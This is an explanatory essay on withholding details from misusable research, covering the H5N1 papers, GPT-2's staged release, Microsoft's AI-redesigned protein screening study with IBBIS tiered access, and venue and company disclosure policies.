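The benefit of withholding details from a misusable result depends mainly on how much a misuser needs them. In the earlier example, 100 amateurs who read a preprint had about a 63% chance of causing harm between them. Suppose that acceptance doubles their number to 200, but the conference persuades the authors to withhold the code, which cuts each reader's chance of success from 1% to 0.2%. The overall chance of harm falls to about 33%. The missing code would hardly hinder experts. If ten of them each had a 40% chance of success without it, at least one would almost certainly succeed.

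These invented numbers illustrate an advantage of conditional acceptance. Authors have a reason to remove the code while they still hope to get into the conference, but not once it has rejected them. This advantage disappears if the code is already online.

### The bird-flu papers of 2011–12

Late in 2011, two teams submitted papers to *Science* and *Nature* on whether the H5N1 bird-flu virus could become transmissible through the air between mammals. American officials asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) to review them. Epstein (2025) notes in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* that the board had no legal power over the journals. In December, all 23 members voted to recommend that the journals publish the papers without the details that could enable misuse. The journals and the researchers agreed, but *Science*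 wanted a written plan from the government for giving the missing details to responsible scientists who asked for them.

Ken Berns, a member of the board, told Holtcamp that no good international mechanism existed for passing on the details and no agency was willing to take on the job. In February 2012, after a meeting at the World Health Organization, 22 scientists and health officials from 11 countries called for full publication.

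The board reconsidered in March, after the researchers had revised both papers. It voted unanimously to recommend publishing one in full, and 12 to 6 to recommend publishing the data, methods and conclusions of the other after some corrections. According to NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), the majority thought the revised papers would not enable misuse in the near term and might help health officials watch for dangerous strains. They also feared that withholding the results would damage international cooperation. The six dissenters thought one of the papers did enable misuse, and that existing surveillance was too weak to benefit from it soon.

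In April the heads of the US health department and the National Institutes of Health accepted the board's advice, as The Scientist reported. *Nature* published its paper in May and *Science* followed in June.

This is only weak evidence that leaving out details can't work. The board had changed its mind about the danger as well as the remedy, and both the majority and the dissenters called for a controlled system for sharing sensitive findings. Berns's account suggests that the original plan failed largely because nobody had set up such a system before the papers arrived.

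American policy has since put more weight on reviewing risky biological research before it gets funding, but Epstein notes that the rules cover only work the government pays for. A similar rule for AI would miss most research that companies fund themselves.

### What followed GPT-2

OpenAI published the GPT-2 paper in February 2019 but withheld the full trained model. It then released larger versions in stages. Two computer-science graduates released their own copy of the full-sized model in August, before OpenAI released the original in November. When OpenAI released it, the company said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far.

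The delay in releasing GPT-2 may have prevented some misuse, or there may have been little to prevent. Leibowicz and colleagues suggested judging a delay by what defenders can do with the time, and by whether a small number of organisations could put the defences in place. GPT-2's delay does poorly by these criteria, because no single organisation could protect readers from machine-written text and the detectors researchers built were easy to fool. Some participants in the Leibowicz group's 2019 exercise also warned that news leaks can force an organisation to publish before it is ready.

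### AI-designed proteins and DNA orders

Companies that make DNA to order use software to screen customers' requests for dangerous sequences. In October 2025 *Science* published a paper by Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft and colleagues, which found that AI tools could redesign proteins of concern so that the software often missed them. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* describes how the team combined a delay with managed access.

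The project began in late 2023. For ten months the researchers worked confidentially with DNA companies, biosecurity organisations and policymakers to improve the screening software. They told the wider industry in about July 2024, once better software was available, and posted a preprint that December. The delay was useful because there were few defenders to warn, and a software update helped all of them. This approach would work less well for a new voice-cloning method, because researchers could not warn everyone who might receive a fake call.

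Experts gave the team contradictory advice about how much to publish. The researchers left out some sensitive details and explained why, but the peer reviewers at *Science* asked for some of them. The team then made an arrangement with the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit that now controls access to the material.

Applicants tell IBBIS who they are, where they work and what they want the material for, and a committee of biosecurity experts decides whether to grant access. One of the three tiers contains the redesigned protein sequences, another adds whether the screening software caught each one, and the last contains the code. Approved users sign an agreement that includes a duty of confidentiality. The terms allow IBBIS to lift restrictions if the risk subsides, and provide for another organisation to take over if IBBIS can't continue.

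Tessa Alexanian of IBBIS said on a Microsoft podcast that most people with a legitimate reason should be able to get the data. Applicants need an affiliation with a recognisable institution or a good explanation for not having one. IBBIS gives rejected applicants a list of reasons, which they can contest.

The researchers decided what to restrict by asking how much each item would add to what someone could already do with freely available tools. This let them include a lot in the final paper that they had left out of the preprint. Alexanian added that people who had read vaguer warnings about AI and biology found this one much more convincing because it contained data. Leaving out too much can therefore make a warning less convincing, even if it also makes misuse harder.

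The arrangement has some weaknesses. Alexanian is a co-author of the *Science* paper, so the organisation that controls access is not fully independent of the researchers whose work outsiders may want to check. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to run the scheme permanently, which few university teams could afford. The process was also slow. Wittmann said the first fix took a week or two, but the team then spent one and a half to nearly two years working out what to publish and how.

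Other researchers may be able to copy the system more quickly. Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) used it again in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, a follow-up study of the improved software. Anyone can read their conclusions, but readers who want to check them against the supplementary data have to apply to IBBIS for access. Most of the team had worked on the first paper, so their reuse of the system doesn't show how well it works for outsiders.

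A venue can leave access control to another repository. Jennifer Gibson of Dryad, an online store for research data, told a National Academies workshop that when its staff decide not to publish a dataset, they refer the authors to repositories with tighter controls.

Managed access also has an advantage over withholding details. In *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, Carter and Butchello (2026) argue that managed access provides a basis for overseeing how people use a tool after they get it. But vetting takes time, which matters most in an emergency. The blog post *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) suggests that one proposed system for grading biological data might have restricted much of the early research on the virus.

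### Recommendations and current rules

The Partnership on AI's *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021) made six recommendations, two for each of three groups.

- **Researchers** should report what their paper contributes and why they did the work, its possible consequences, and how much computing power it used. They should also make discussion of consequences a normal part of research.
- **Research leaders** should review possible harms early, while a project can still change, and praise people who point out risks.
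- **Conferences and journals** should have peer reviewers judge how well authors have engaged with the consequences. A separate group of experts from several fields should decide whether the danger is a reason to withhold the paper.

If that group finds a serious risk in a paper that is otherwise good enough to accept, it should look for a way to publish the work in some form. The Partnership on AI suggests removing parts of the paper, releasing it in stages or giving the code only to vetted people.

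The Partnership also warns venues not to judge a paper only by the risks its authors list, because that would give authors a reason to hide the worst ones. A detailed list could also help misusers, so a venue might require it for review but cut parts of it before publication. Reporting computing power has a similar drawback that the Partnership doesn't mention. The figure helps reviewers judge who could afford to copy a system, but it also helps misusers judge whether they could.

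NeurIPS, ICML and USENIX Security now follow parts of this advice in the questions they ask authors or reviewers. *Science* went further by accepting the IBBIS arrangement. Microsoft believes this was the first time a leading journal had formally endorsed tiered access for dangerous information. An AI conference that wanted to do the same would need people to judge access requests for years after the meeting, when its organisers had moved on.

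*Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* argues that ethics statements achieve little when nobody has the power to act on them. It proposes leaving publication unrestricted and giving universities, funders and affected communities a legally protected veto over later transfer and use, for example when a military contractor wants the technology. Other researchers could still replicate the work. The veto might restrain a company that needs a licence or a university partner, but it would not stop a criminal who had read the paper.

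### What companies hold back

AI companies can have commercial as well as safety reasons for partial publication. Microsoft delayed its protein paper so that defenders could prepare. Google DeepMind's six-month embargo applies to papers it considers strategically sensitive, which suggests that the company is protecting a commercial lead at least as much as the public. The Partnership on AI proposes that authors disclose any edits their employer made to a paper.

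Companies also withhold the models their papers describe. On 30 September 2026 Google said it would keep Gemini 4 Argon, then its most powerful model, from the public for now, according to AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that some employees of the two companies fear certain unreleased models are too unsafe to release at all. If a company publishes a paper about such a model, reviewers and readers have to take most of the results on trust.

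Outside evaluators with special access could check those results, much as approved scientists can check the protein data. But Anthropic and OpenAI have sought significant control over what evaluators publish because they worry about revealing trade secrets, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026). A company that can veto a critical finding has more power over its critics than IBBIS has over the scientists it approves, at least on the terms Microsoft describes. An independent committee could reduce this problem by deciding which details are dangerous and which are only embarrassing or commercially valuable.

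### Announcing that it can be done

The main objection to partial publication is that readers still learn that the result is possible, and a respected venue makes the claim more credible. Hagendorff, borrowing Bostrom's term "idea hazard", notes that the mere idea of using machine learning in a certain way may prompt somebody to try it. A rival who knows that a problem has a solution can also invest in finding it with much less fear of wasting money.

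One reply is that the announcement may be the most useful part of the paper. When the NSABB first asked for details to be left out of the bird-flu papers, it still wanted the journals to publish the finding that the virus could become a pandemic threat. Until then, scientists had not known whether it could. Health officials could prepare for that possibility without knowing how to bring it about.

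Hagendorff himself gives another reply, which is that the fewer details researchers share, the more expertise a misuser needs to reproduce the work. This protection is probably getting weaker. Jaime Yassif of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security non-profit, expects biological AI tools to become much easier for non-experts to use as developers combine them with general-purpose AI systems. General-purpose systems can also write software from a description, so leaving out the code may no longer delay a misuser for long. Data that took years to collect, or a model that cost millions to train, should be harder to replace.

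The timing of disclosure also affects the risk. Wittmann and colleagues told the public about the weakness in DNA screening after companies had improved their software, so anyone who learned of it from the announcement had already lost much of the chance to exploit it. Delaying disclosure until a fix is in place is not an option when no defence exists.
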